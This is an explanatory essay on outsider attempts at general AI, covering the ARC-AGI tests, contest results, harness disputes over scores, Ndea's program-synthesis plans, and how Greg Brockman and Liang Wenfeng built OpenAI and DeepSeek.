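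Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it sees of the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from that experience. Nobody can calculate this exactly, because the full definition depends on the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general procedure can find.

Chollet therefore made a practical substitute, a set of grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Solving them takes only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes. Every solver gets the same few examples.

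One of the public puzzles shows green lines on a black grid. In each example, the second grid is the same drawing with some black squares turned yellow. Yellow fills every closed green loop, and open shapes stay empty. A loop counts as closed even where its squares touch only at the corners. A possible first guess, that a square turns yellow when it has green on both sides, fails in a larger example where whole blocks turn yellow, including squares that don't meet that condition.

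You can write that rule as a short program that starts at the edge of the grid, spreads through every black square it can reach without moving diagonally, and paints the remaining black squares yellow. The solver then has two attempts at a new grid and must get every square right.

The test measures the denominator of Chollet's formula least well. A language model has read far more than any person, and the score doesn't account for that. The puzzles are meant to be new enough that this reading doesn't help, but that gets harder to guarantee as ARC becomes famous. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed Google's Gemini 3 correctly using ARC's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or explained the code.

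### Three years of contests

| Contest and test | Limits on each entry | Winner | Laboratory models on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | One P100 GPU, 12 hours | The ARChitects, 53.5% | o1-preview, 18%; in December, o3, 75.7% to 87.5% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4 GPUs, 12 hours | NVARC, 24.0% | Claude Opus 4.5, 37.6% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4 GPUs, 12 hours | Yi-Chia Chen, 91.25% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, 84.6% in February |
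| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU, nine hours | Tufa Labs, 72.6% | Claude Fable 5.2, 81.2%; GPT-6.2 Astra, 70.3% or 100% |

The two columns of scores come from different sets of puzzles. Contest entries run offline on a private set. To test a laboratory's model, ARC Prize has to send puzzles to the laboratory's servers, so it uses a separate "semi-private" set. The organisers try to make the two sets equally difficult, but a gap of a few points between the columns may not reflect a real difference in ability.

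Small teams were well ahead when the 2024 contest closed. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, but wouldn't publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects. Both teams used test-time training: they trained the model a little more on each puzzle before answering it. A puzzle has only a few examples, but the software can rotate, reflect and recolour them to make more. There are eight ways to turn or flip a square grid and 362,880 ways to swap the nine colours other than black, so each example has about 2.9 million variants. The software hides one example, trains the model to predict it from the others, and repeats this with many variants.

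The ARChitects used an 8-billion-parameter language model that NVIDIA had adapted from one by Mistral. After extra training, their program searched for likely answers and checked each one by rotating and recolouring the puzzle. A correct answer should remain likely in every version, so they multiplied each candidate's probabilities across the versions and kept the one with the highest product.

Other entrants used program search, which looks for a short program that turns every example input into its output. ARC Prize observed that program search and direct prediction tend to solve different puzzles, and that combining them works better than either alone.

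The small teams' lead lasted less than six weeks after the contest closed. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much computation. The higher score passed the 85% threshold for the contest's $600,000 grand prize, though by a later estimate it cost about $4,500 a puzzle, which would have been far outside the contest's limits.

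### Cheap entries and tiny networks

ARC-AGI-2, which replaced the first test in March 2025, was meant to be harder to solve by brute force. According to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public. The human score is therefore 100% for the group, though most individuals would score lower.

The winning entry in 2025 cost 20 cents a puzzle, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20, according to ARC Prize. Claude scored about one and a half times as high for 11 times the price. But the contest limits only the cost of answering. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, and entrants can spend whatever they like on training beforehand. NVARC had trained its 4-billion-parameter model on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles, and both of its members worked for NVIDIA. The runners-up also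 had a sponsor for their computing.

Some individuals did better by starting with a laboratory's model. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) lists the results of Eric Pang, whose software had xAI's Grok 4 write programs, test them and build on the ones that worked. Pang's software scored 26% on ARC-AGI-2 at $3.97 a puzzle, while Grok 4 alone scored 16% at $2.17.

ARC Prize gave its 2025 best paper award, worth $50,000, to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung for *Less is More*. The paper describes a network with only 7 million parameters, more than 500 times fewer than NVARC's. The network keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad. It revises the scratchpad several times, then the draft, and then repeats the cycle. Reusing the same two layers for every revision lets a very small network do a long calculation. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

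Her network simplified an earlier one, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose designers credited its success to a fast part and a slow part modelled on the brain. ARC Prize's staff analysed that model in August 2025 and found that the hierarchy made little difference and that most of the gain came from repeatedly revising the answer. Researchers have kept working on these networks, for example in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026).

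People can attempt the ARC tests without a company. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on those of ARC-AGI-2.

Both networks learned from ARC puzzles and, unlike GPT-6, can do nothing but solve them. They are good evidence that one person can still find a much more efficient method, but nobody yet knows whether the method would help with problems that don't fit on a grid.

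### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a player receiving a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. One game has arms that extend, retract and rotate, and another is a maze with guards on patrol. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

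Here the score measures efficiency directly, by dividing the number of actions a typical person takes on each level by the number the model takes. The rules at launch squared this ratio, so a model that needed ten times as many actions as a person scored 1% for the level.

AI labs' models did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores pointed to something deep or were "a fleeting artifact" that would disappear once models had better memory.

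OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official test had handicapped Sol by leaving two memory settings off. One setting lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other condenses a long history so that it fits in the model's context window. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

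That same month, Zeng and colleagues reported a larger improvement from changing only the software around the models. Their program made a model write each game's rules as code, check the code against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%, and a combination of two Anthropic models reached 99%. These figures are probably too high, because the group measured them itself on games anyone could study in advance, and it replayed the worst games with a stronger model and kept the better score. Still, the models seem to have had much of the ability already.

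### Which of Astra's scores counts

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% in September with the same weights on the same games. The difference is the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, condensing that reasoning when it gets too long.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argued that OpenAI had taken credit for the higher figure, which the surrounding software had produced. ARC Prize now publishes both figures. It prefers the standard harness for comparing companies because every model gets the same interface. It also thinks a real AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

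The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing laboratories, but 99.9% seems a better measure of whether an LLM can learn an unfamiliar game. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and doesn't let the model run code. It prevents the test from deleting the model's reasoning after every move, and human players can remember their reasoning too.

The results at different reasoning settings support this. With the standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapter, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning turned off. So Astra could nearly always work out the rules, but it often failed to write down everything it would need later. This counts somewhat against Brockman's view that a model's written notes are an adequate memory, though Astra didn't have to change its weights in either case.

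At its highest setting and with the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical person among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested. The organisers acknowledged that they had been wrong to expect AI to need far more trial and error than people even when it won.

The claim that LLMs can't learn an unfamiliar environment is therefore no longer reasonable. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the advance genuine but doubted that it would extend to open-ended real-world problems. The games are turn-based and fully predictable, and each has a definite end. Astra also learns each game separately and keeps nothing in its weights afterwards, so the result doesn't address Voss's and Carmack's complaint about the lack of lasting learning. But it gives Carmack more reason to worry that pretrained models will absorb his part of the field.

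### What small teams did with open models

In the 2026 contest, individuals finally beat the target. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a score no entrant had come close to a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Yi-Chia Chen won the grand prize. Chen received about $450,000 in total. Across the two tests, 8,466 teams entered.

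The hardware for ARC-AGI-2 hadn't changed since 2025, so better methods and better starting models must explain the jump from 24% to 91%. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) shows how much the starting model can contribute. His entry scored 87% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. It used a free Chinese model with 176 billion parameters, 44 times as many as NVARC's.

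At the usual 16 bits per parameter, that model needs 352 gigabytes of memory, but the contest's four L4 cards have 96 between them. To make it fit, Frieder removed some of the model's parts and stored most of the rest at three bits per parameter, which brought the total under about 66 gigabytes. Several copies of the model then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another reviewed their answers. For the games, the model kept files of rules it had confirmed and ideas it had ruled out.

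Tufa Labs' winning score on ARC-AGI-3 is slightly higher than the 70.3% that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the standard harness. ARC Prize describes Tufa's prize-winning entry from June as a small open LLM that played by writing and running Python. But contestants design their own harnesses, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its own adapter. By that comparison the small team was behind OpenAI, though not by much given that it had only one graphics card and nine hours.

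Entries trained from scratch did much worse. The best one Faisal mentions, a 76-million-parameter network, scored 36% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The contest therefore shows that small teams can adapt large models very well and cheaply, but it gives much less support to the idea that they can do without the companies that train those models.

### Ndea

Knoop and Chollet founded Ndea in January 2025 to build the kind of system they thought ARC required. It plans to combine deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples. Chollet thinks each makes up for what the other lacks. Deep learning handles messy input well but needs a lot of data. Program synthesis can capture a rule exactly from two or three examples, but finding the right program takes an enormous search.

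Suppose a programming language has 100 operations and the rule takes ten of them in order. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible programs, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about three million years to try them all. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, there would be 5¹⁰ programs, fewer than ten million, and the search would take about ten seconds.

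However, the network has to include the right operation at every step. If it does so 95% of the time at each step, it gets through all ten steps in only about 60% of cases. It must also have learned to identify promising steps in problems unlike any it was trained on, which is close to the ability Ndea is trying to create.

Ndea has remained a small remote company and has said little about its progress. It publishes interviews with researchers who work on program synthesis, but it doesn't appear to have released a system or an ARC score of its own.

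Others have produced evidence for its central idea. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program search with no neural network. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's network, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, higher than the 24% that won in 2025, though the two scores come from different puzzles.

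But the large laboratories' models now do much of this too. When ARC Prize gave Astra somewhere to run code, it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. Even when it couldn't run code, it invented a compact notation for each game's rules. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic methods for years, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". Chollet could reasonably feel the same, but it is awkward for Ndea. If an LLM can write the programs and guide the search itself, Ndea's remaining advantage would have to be greater efficiency, which it has yet to demonstrate.

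### Did OpenAI delay AGI?

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by probably five to ten years. He said this was because OpenAI had stopped publishing its best research, prompting other laboratories to do the same, and because LLMs had drawn so much money and attention that hardly anyone was working on anything else.

The first complaint is still partly valid, especially for small teams, which can't build on unpublished methods. Frieder could compete because a company had released its model's weights.

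The second has held up poorly. Chollet was right that simply making models larger had done little to raise their ARC scores. But OpenAI's o3 passed the grand-prize mark six months after he spoke, and its successor nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's release. Chollet now says that progress has been twice as fast as he predicted, and he has brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

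The size of the supposed delay is also hard to believe. If AGI by Chollet's standard arrives in 2030, a ten-year delay means it would have come in 2020 without OpenAI. That was the year of GPT-3, two years before ChatGPT drew in most of the money. A five-year delay would put it in 2025, when the best contest entry that didn't depend on a laboratory's model still failed more than four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2.

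## Greg Brockman and Liang Wenfeng: outsiders who built large laboratories

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, left MIT in 2010 to join the payments company Stripe, where he became chief technology officer and, by his own count, helped the company grow from 4 employees to 250. Liang Wenfeng ran a fund that used computers to trade on the Chinese markets before he founded DeepSeek, whose AI models anyone can download. Neither had a career in AI research, but both ended up with laboratories at or near the front of the field, which none of the founders who kept their teams small has achieved.

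### Brockman retrains

Brockman had liked the idea of a machine that learns since he read Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence as a beginner programmer. He told Stratechery that when he asked his professors at Harvard about AI research, they showed him language software full of hand-written rules, which he thought would never scale to AGI. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising images. Over the next few years he kept seeing "deep learning for X" on Hacker News, a programmers' forum.

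Brockman asked two friends in the field, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, where to start. He recalls in *My path to OpenAI* that he read an introductory book by Michael Nielsen and practised on Kaggle, a site that runs prediction contests, where he led his first contest for a while. That was about all the training he had when OpenAI launched in December 2015.

Brockman then spent three years at OpenAI without learning to do machine learning properly, as he admitted in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* in 2019. His colleagues always needed his software skills, so he kept putting it off. When they decided to train a program to play Dota 2, a complicated team battle game, someone first had to make the game usable for training without access to its source code. This was hard systems programming, which Brockman was very good at. He broke out of the restricted environment in which the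 game runs players' scripts, and wrote software that extracted the state of play from moment to moment.

Brockman felt "half blind" working on OpenAI's Dota project. At Stripe he had known the whole product and could change any part of it, but on Dota he sometimes solved a difficult software problem that a small change to the machine learning would have made unnecessary.

In July 2017 Brockman tried to train a network to imitate recorded human play. He lost track of which code had produced which result, and small bugs corrupted his experiments for some time before he found them. Such bugs are harder to notice than those in a payments system, which often cause an error message or a wrong amount. A network with a bug may still learn, but slightly less well, and the programmer has no correct answer to compare it with. A colleague used Brockman's network as the starting point for one tactic,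 then found a way to do better without it.

He tried again in November 2018, this time with three months set aside. He wrote small language models, then took OpenAI's GPT-1 and trained it further on conversations. It wrote long replies painfully slowly, because for each new word his simple code made the model process all the earlier words again. Writing 1,000 words that way means processing

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 1,000 = 500,500

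words. If the program keeps a cache of its intermediate results, it has to process only 1,000. Adding the cache meant changing the entire model, and Brockman threw away several attempts before it worked. By then he understood how every part fitted together. A programmer's instinct to make slow code faster had taught him what he had failed to learn in three years.

Brockman concluded that most good programmers who are willing to learn the mathematics could do the same, and that his main obstacle had been his reluctance to be a beginner again. His essay ends by inviting engineers to apply to OpenAI, so he had a reason to be encouraging. He had also spent three years in the same office as some of the best researchers in the world before his three months of study. When he started a real project afterwards, two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, advised him. Pachocki and another colleague,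 Szymon Sidor, then joined the project full-time.

### What he built and whom he hired

Brockman helped build Gym, a toolkit that gave reinforcement-learning researchers a standard set of problems. He also helped build the Dota environment and the service through which other companies' programmers use OpenAI's models. He told Stratechery that the skill he had brought from Stripe was learning an unfamiliar field thoroughly and then giving other people a simple way to use it. During ChatGPT's first days in 2022, one of the worst bottlenecks was the login system, a common web-engineering problem.

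Other people supplied most of the research ideas. Pachocki and Sidor questioned the common view at OpenAI that reinforcement learning wouldn't scale, wrote a system for training across many machines, and kept making the training runs bigger. Brockman called this the core breakthrough behind the Dota program, which beat the world champions in 2019.

Brockman's most valuable contribution may have been recruiting. Cade Metz reported in Wired in 2016 that Brockman got a list of leading researchers from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, took ten of them to a winery, and persuaded nine to join. Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, became research director. OpenAI's tax filings show that it paid him $1.9 million in 2016, more than the whole Thousand Brains Project received in a year from its Gates Foundation grant.

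OpenAI announced its launch with nine founding members, including Brockman and Sutskever, and a promised $1 billion from donors, but later said it had received only about $130 million. It had around 100 employees by March 2019. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, VentureBeat reported, fifty times what Carmack later raised for Keen. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, it still had well under 200 employees, but Microsoft had built it a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI now employs several thousand people, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in it in February 2026.

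### A trading fund with ten thousand GPUs

Liang is a less clear case of an outsider. He studied electronic engineering at Zhejiang University, and his master's thesis was about making cheap cameras follow a moving target, which is a kind of AI research, according to *Liang Wenfeng*, a profile on the business writer Peter Fisk's website. But after graduating he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried one application after another until he had some success in finance, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023). In 2015 he founded High-Flyer, a fund that trades using mathematical models.

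By 2021 High-Flyer was managing more than 100 billion yuan. Even a 1% management fee would bring in 1 billion yuan a year, the same amount the fund spent on Firefly II, a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs. An earlier cluster, with 1,100 GPUs, had cost about 200 million yuan. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few GPUs and that he bought the rest mostly out of curiosity. He compared it to buying a piano because you can afford one and your family is eager to play.

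Liang saw GPT-3 in 2020 and concluded that AI would need a great deal of computing power, so he bought about as many GPUs as Microsoft had provided for OpenAI. In 2022 the United States restricted the sale of such chips to China, and Fortune (2025) judged that the stockpile had been critical. A rival who reached the same conclusion after ChatGPT came out would have found the chips much harder to buy.

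Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023, at first with some staff on loan from High-Flyer. Venture capitalists were reluctant to fund research because they wanted products and an early exit. Liang could start without them, using High-Flyer's profits and GPUs he already owned.

Liang hired for ability rather than experience. He told Yu that an experienced person will say without thinking how a job should be done, while an inexperienced one has to keep working it out. In a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said the people who built the company's second model, V2, were mostly new graduates of top universities, doctoral students near the end of their studies, and people a few years out of university. None had come back from a job abroad. They could use the cluster without asking permission, and Liang read papers and wrote code every day.

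These recruits were young, but many were already training as AI researchers. Liang's hiring is therefore evidence that a laboratory can do without famous researchers, but not that it can do without specialists.

### Doing more with each GPU

In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice as much computing as the best foreign ones because their models and training methods were less efficient, and twice as much again because the models learned less from the same data. DeepSeek couldn't simply buy four times as many chips, so its engineers worked on efficiency.

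DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, or weights. It uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, to process each word, whereas an ordinary network uses all of its parameters. This design, called a mixture of experts, dates from 1991. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks called experts. For each word, a router scores these experts and sends the word to the best eight. The layer then combines their outputs with that of one more expert, which processes every word.

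A router can easily end up choosing the same few experts, which then get most of the training while the GPUs holding the others sit idle. V3 prevents this by adding a bonus to each expert's score, which the software lowers when the expert is overloaded and raises when it is underused. Numenta's spatial pooler used a similar bonus, although DeepSeek's engineers were trying to save computing rather than imitate the brain.

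The other main saving is in the kind of cache that Brockman had added to GPT-1. To write the next word, a transformer compares it with all the earlier ones, so it stores some numbers for each of them. With V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers for every word in each of 61 layers. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers, from which the network can recover what it needs, plus 64 that record the word's position. At two bytes per number, the cache for a text of 100,000 words is

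- 100,000 × 61 × 32,768 × 2 bytes ≈ 400 gigabytes with ordinary attention
- 100,000 × 61 × 576 × 2 bytes ≈ 7 gigabytes with DeepSeek's

The GPUs that DeepSeek used for V3 each have 80 gigabytes of memory, so the second cache fits easily on one GPU, while the first would need at least five. (ChinaTalk's translation gives a smaller saving for V2, with memory use cut to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount.) Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had been summarising how attention methods had developed. DeepSeek then gave him a team, which took months to make the idea work.

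### Learning from answers a program can check

DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. The team gave the model mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, so a simple program could mark its work. For each problem, the model wrote a group of attempts. The training then compared each attempt's reward *r* with the others in its group:

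advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If the model gets four of 16 attempts right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Comparing attempts with one another also removes the need for a second large network, which earlier methods used to predict how well the model should do.

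In one experiment, the team trained a model without worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek's paper of January 2025 reports that the model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its answers got longer, and it began to go back and check its own steps. But its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so for the released version the team started training with thousands of readable examples.

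The method works only when answers can be checked reliably, which is possible for an equation but not for a letter of condolence. Liang had already called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for AGI and compared them to the board game Go.

OpenAI's o1 had shown four months before R1 that reinforcement learning could produce this sort of reasoning, but OpenAI had kept the details secret. The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo, in an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said that R1 was not an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1" but extremely fast development "from 1 to 100". That seems a fair description of R1, but DeepSeek's compressed attention was more original, and other companies, including its Chinese rival Moonshot, have since built it into their own models. Researchers elsewhere have also adopted DeepSeek's way of comparing attempts. Liang's laboratory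 has therefore produced components that the rest of the field uses, which is what Carmack hoped to do.

### What V3 cost

V3 became famous for costing less than $6 million. The figure comes from multiplying the hours of GPU time in the final training run by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs in about 57 days. It later said that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

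DeepSeek said plainly that the $5.6 million excluded its earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries, and it counts GPU use at an hourly rate, although the company had to have a cluster available all the time. Firefly II alone had cost about $155 million at the exchange rate of the time, nearly 28 times as much as the run. ChinaTalk reports that the chip analyst Dylan Patel's best guess was that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 newer-generation GPUs. At roughly $25,000 each, 50,000 would cost $1.25 billion.

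V3's final training run cost about a quarter of what Carmack raised, so Keen could perhaps have repeated it once DeepSeek had published the method. But to train V3 before then, Keen would have had to develop the method itself, and V3's technical report credits about 200 people.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

In October 2026 DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 became the highest-ranked open model on Code Arena's leaderboard for building web pages, only 12 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *夯爆！DeepSeek又拿下全球第一* (2026), the model cost about a tenth as much to use as Moonshot's Kimi K3, the open model it overtook.

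It is also popular. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍*, reported that in the last week of November it handled almost 40% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Liu cautions that OpenRouter's figures exclude the companies' own apps and services, so they don't measure the whole market. On a broader index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the top ten models all came from outside China, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 11th. DeepSeek therefore leads the open models on price and use, at least on OpenRouter, but not on overall ability.

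Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the problem. In June 2026 he took outside investment for the first time, in a round of about 50 billion yuan that valued DeepSeek at about $59 billion. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he put in about 20 billion yuan himself, which helped him keep control. Another round in October raised nearly $16 billion, according to *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* (The Information). *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (Global Times, 2026) says the new money will go mainly to computing, and mentions reports that a large data centre is under construction in Inner Mongolia.

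DeepSeek said in June that it would at least double the staff of every department (AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek plans to at least double staff in all departments*, 2026). By September it was advertising 150 engineering jobs, mainly for people with two to ten years of experience (Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Unicorn DeepSeek Is on the Hunt for 150 Engineers*). Liang told his investors that he was still pursuing AGI, so by his own standard he hasn't succeeded yet.

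### Engineers without doctorates

Some of the most important people inside the large laboratories also lacked the usual credentials. Alec Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 from a start-up he had helped to found as a student. In 2017 he, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. They had not trained the network to detect opinions, but knowing the writer's opinion helps predict what comes next. The following year Radford was the lead author of the paper that introduced GPT-1.

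The review experiment took a month on four GPUs, which an individual could have afforded. But Radford had Sutskever as a collaborator, and his employer, OpenAI, could later try the same idea on 10,000 GPUs, as it did with GPT-3. The first of the GPT-3 paper's 31 authors was Tom Brown, a start-up engineer who had taught himself machine learning. Brown later co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, Olah and others. Olah, one of the two friends who had told Brockman what to read, has no university degree.

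ChinaTalk compares Radford with the young researcher behind DeepSeek's compressed attention, and argues that a clever, determined person in their twenties can advance AI algorithms without the doctorate and years of experience that chip manufacturing demands. Brockman thinks great engineers can contribute as much to AI as great researchers, because so much of the work is building and studying software. Radford and Brown are good evidence that a doctorate isn't necessary, but both had specialists to correct them, so they are much weaker evidence about working alone. The examples are also skewed towards success, because engineers who joined a laboratory and discovered nothing did not become famous.

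### What these founders did differently

Brockman and Liang both accepted the method that was already working. Liang told Yu in 2023 that he would begin by reproducing what OpenAI had done, since the basic papers were public. He also said that human thought might itself take place in language. Hawkins and Voss rejected deep learning as the route to general intelligence, while Carmack accepted it but avoided language models. Choosing the common method made progress easier to measure, because DeepSeek could compare each model with its rivals' on the same tests, whereas Carmack had no such comparison for his Sega games.

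When OpenAI was founded in 2015, deep learning was well established for images, but nobody had a recipe for a general language model. OpenAI spent years on games and robots before text became its main business. It committed to deep learning from the beginning and moved its money and people to whichever project was going best, which would be hard for a founder who starts with a theory of the neocortex.

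Hiring specialists helped, but it can't explain the whole difference, because Carmack hired one too, Sutton. OpenAI recruited a whole group of leading researchers at once, and several of them already believed in training larger networks. Keen had six researchers, who disagreed even about basic questions such as whether a program should store its past experience.

Laboratories grow partly because they succeed. Microsoft invested after OpenAI had produced GPT-2 and beaten the Dota champions, and DeepSeek's outside investors arrived more than a year after R1. Hawkins's project would probably have become large too if Monty had suddenly learned to read. But OpenAI and DeepSeek also started with far more resources than the small teams had. Before either laboratory had a language model to show, OpenAI could afford to pay Sutskever $1.9 million and Liang had 10,000 GPUs.

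Even all of this together doesn't guarantee success, and anyone who looks only at OpenAI and DeepSeek will overrate the strategy they shared. Wang Huiwen, who had co-founded the Chinese delivery company Meituan, started a large-model company called Lightyear in early 2023. He withdrew within months, and Meituan absorbed the company. Liang, who said that Wang had borne all the losses himself, expected only two or three of DeepSeek's six main Chinese start-up rivals to survive.

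### Whether they were still outsiders when they succeeded

One could object that neither man was still an outsider when his laboratory became a leader in the field. Brockman had been at OpenAI for more than four years when it published GPT-3. Liang had studied AI at university, and his staff had been buying GPUs for almost a decade when DeepSeek released V3.

Whether someone counts as an outsider depends on their career before they started working on AI. Anyone who works on it long enough to succeed becomes an insider, so disqualifying people for that would rule out successful outsiders by definition. Carmack, for example, has now worked on AI for longer than Brockman had when GPT-3 came out. Brockman counts as an outsider because his preparation was one introductory book and some Kaggle contests. Liang is borderline if we count from university, and more of an insider if we count from 2023,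 because by then he had been running a large AI cluster for some time.

The objection is stronger against the idea that coming from outside was itself an advantage. Brockman's experience at Stripe helped him build systems and recruit people, but by his own account his ignorance of machine learning mostly got in his way. He also co-founded OpenAI with Sutskever, who was very much an insider. Liang believes that inexperience helps people find new solutions, and compressed attention may be an example, but the person who thought of it had been studying the history of attention mechanisms, as an insider would.

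## What the attempts have in common, and what success rate they suggest

Five of the seven attempts stayed small, and two grew into large laboratories. The last column of the table shows which of four possible outcomes each attempt had: general intelligence, a component that others adopt, a useful product, or no lasting result.

| Founder | Start | Money | Team | Central bet | Best public result | Outcome so far |
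|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins (Numenta) | 2005 | Private funds and sales; a $2.7 million grant | 20 at Numenta, 7 at its nonprofit (2025) | Copy the repeated circuit of the neocortex | Monty named 93% of household objects at new angles | Products; a minor component |
| Grand (Lucy, *Phantasia*) | 2000 | A one-year fellowship; over $50,000 from backers | 1 | Build a whole animal, with a brain made of servos | Lucy sometimes told an apple from a banana | No lasting result yet |
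| Voss (Adaptive AI, Aigo) | 2001 | Private funds and sales | About 5 to 15 (2020) | A knowledge graph that learns from conversation | Working phone and chat systems | Products |
| Carmack (Keen) | 2019 | $20 million, after his own money | 6 researchers (2025) | Learn in real time from video games | A robot that learned six Atari games, one at a time | None yet; possibly a component |
| Knoop and Chollet (ARC Prize, Ndea) | 2024 | At least $1 million in prizes; private funds | A small remote company | Combine deep learning with program synthesis | The ARC tests | A component |
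| Brockman (OpenAI) | 2015 | About $130 million in donations, then billions | 9 founders, now several thousand | Deep learning on a growing scale | GPT-6 Astra | Components, products and, in Brockman's view, AGI |
| Liang (DeepSeek) | 2023 | Trading profits; billions from investors since 2026 | About 200 credited on V3 | Reproduce language models, then make them cheaper | V3 and R1 | Components and products |

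Some outcomes are arguable. Outside researchers used Numenta's anomaly benchmark for years, so it counts as a component, even though some of them wrote about its faults. The ARC tests count too, although Chollet designed the first one while working at Google. Grand's *Creatures* was a successful product, but he released it four years before he began Lucy.

### The route each founder chose

The five small teams all avoided some part of the method that now dominates, and the two large laboratories adopted it. This doesn't clearly show that outsiders should adopt the prevailing method, because Grand, Voss and Hawkins started between 2000 and 2005, when deep learning had achieved little and no method had won. They rejected deep learning later, by continuing with their own approaches when it began to work.

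The small teams mostly kept to their plans, while OpenAI switched to whatever was working. Keeping to a plan can be reasonable for someone who wants to pursue a different approach from the rest of the field, as Carmack did, because anyone who keeps switching to whatever gets the best results will soon be working on the same things as everyone else.

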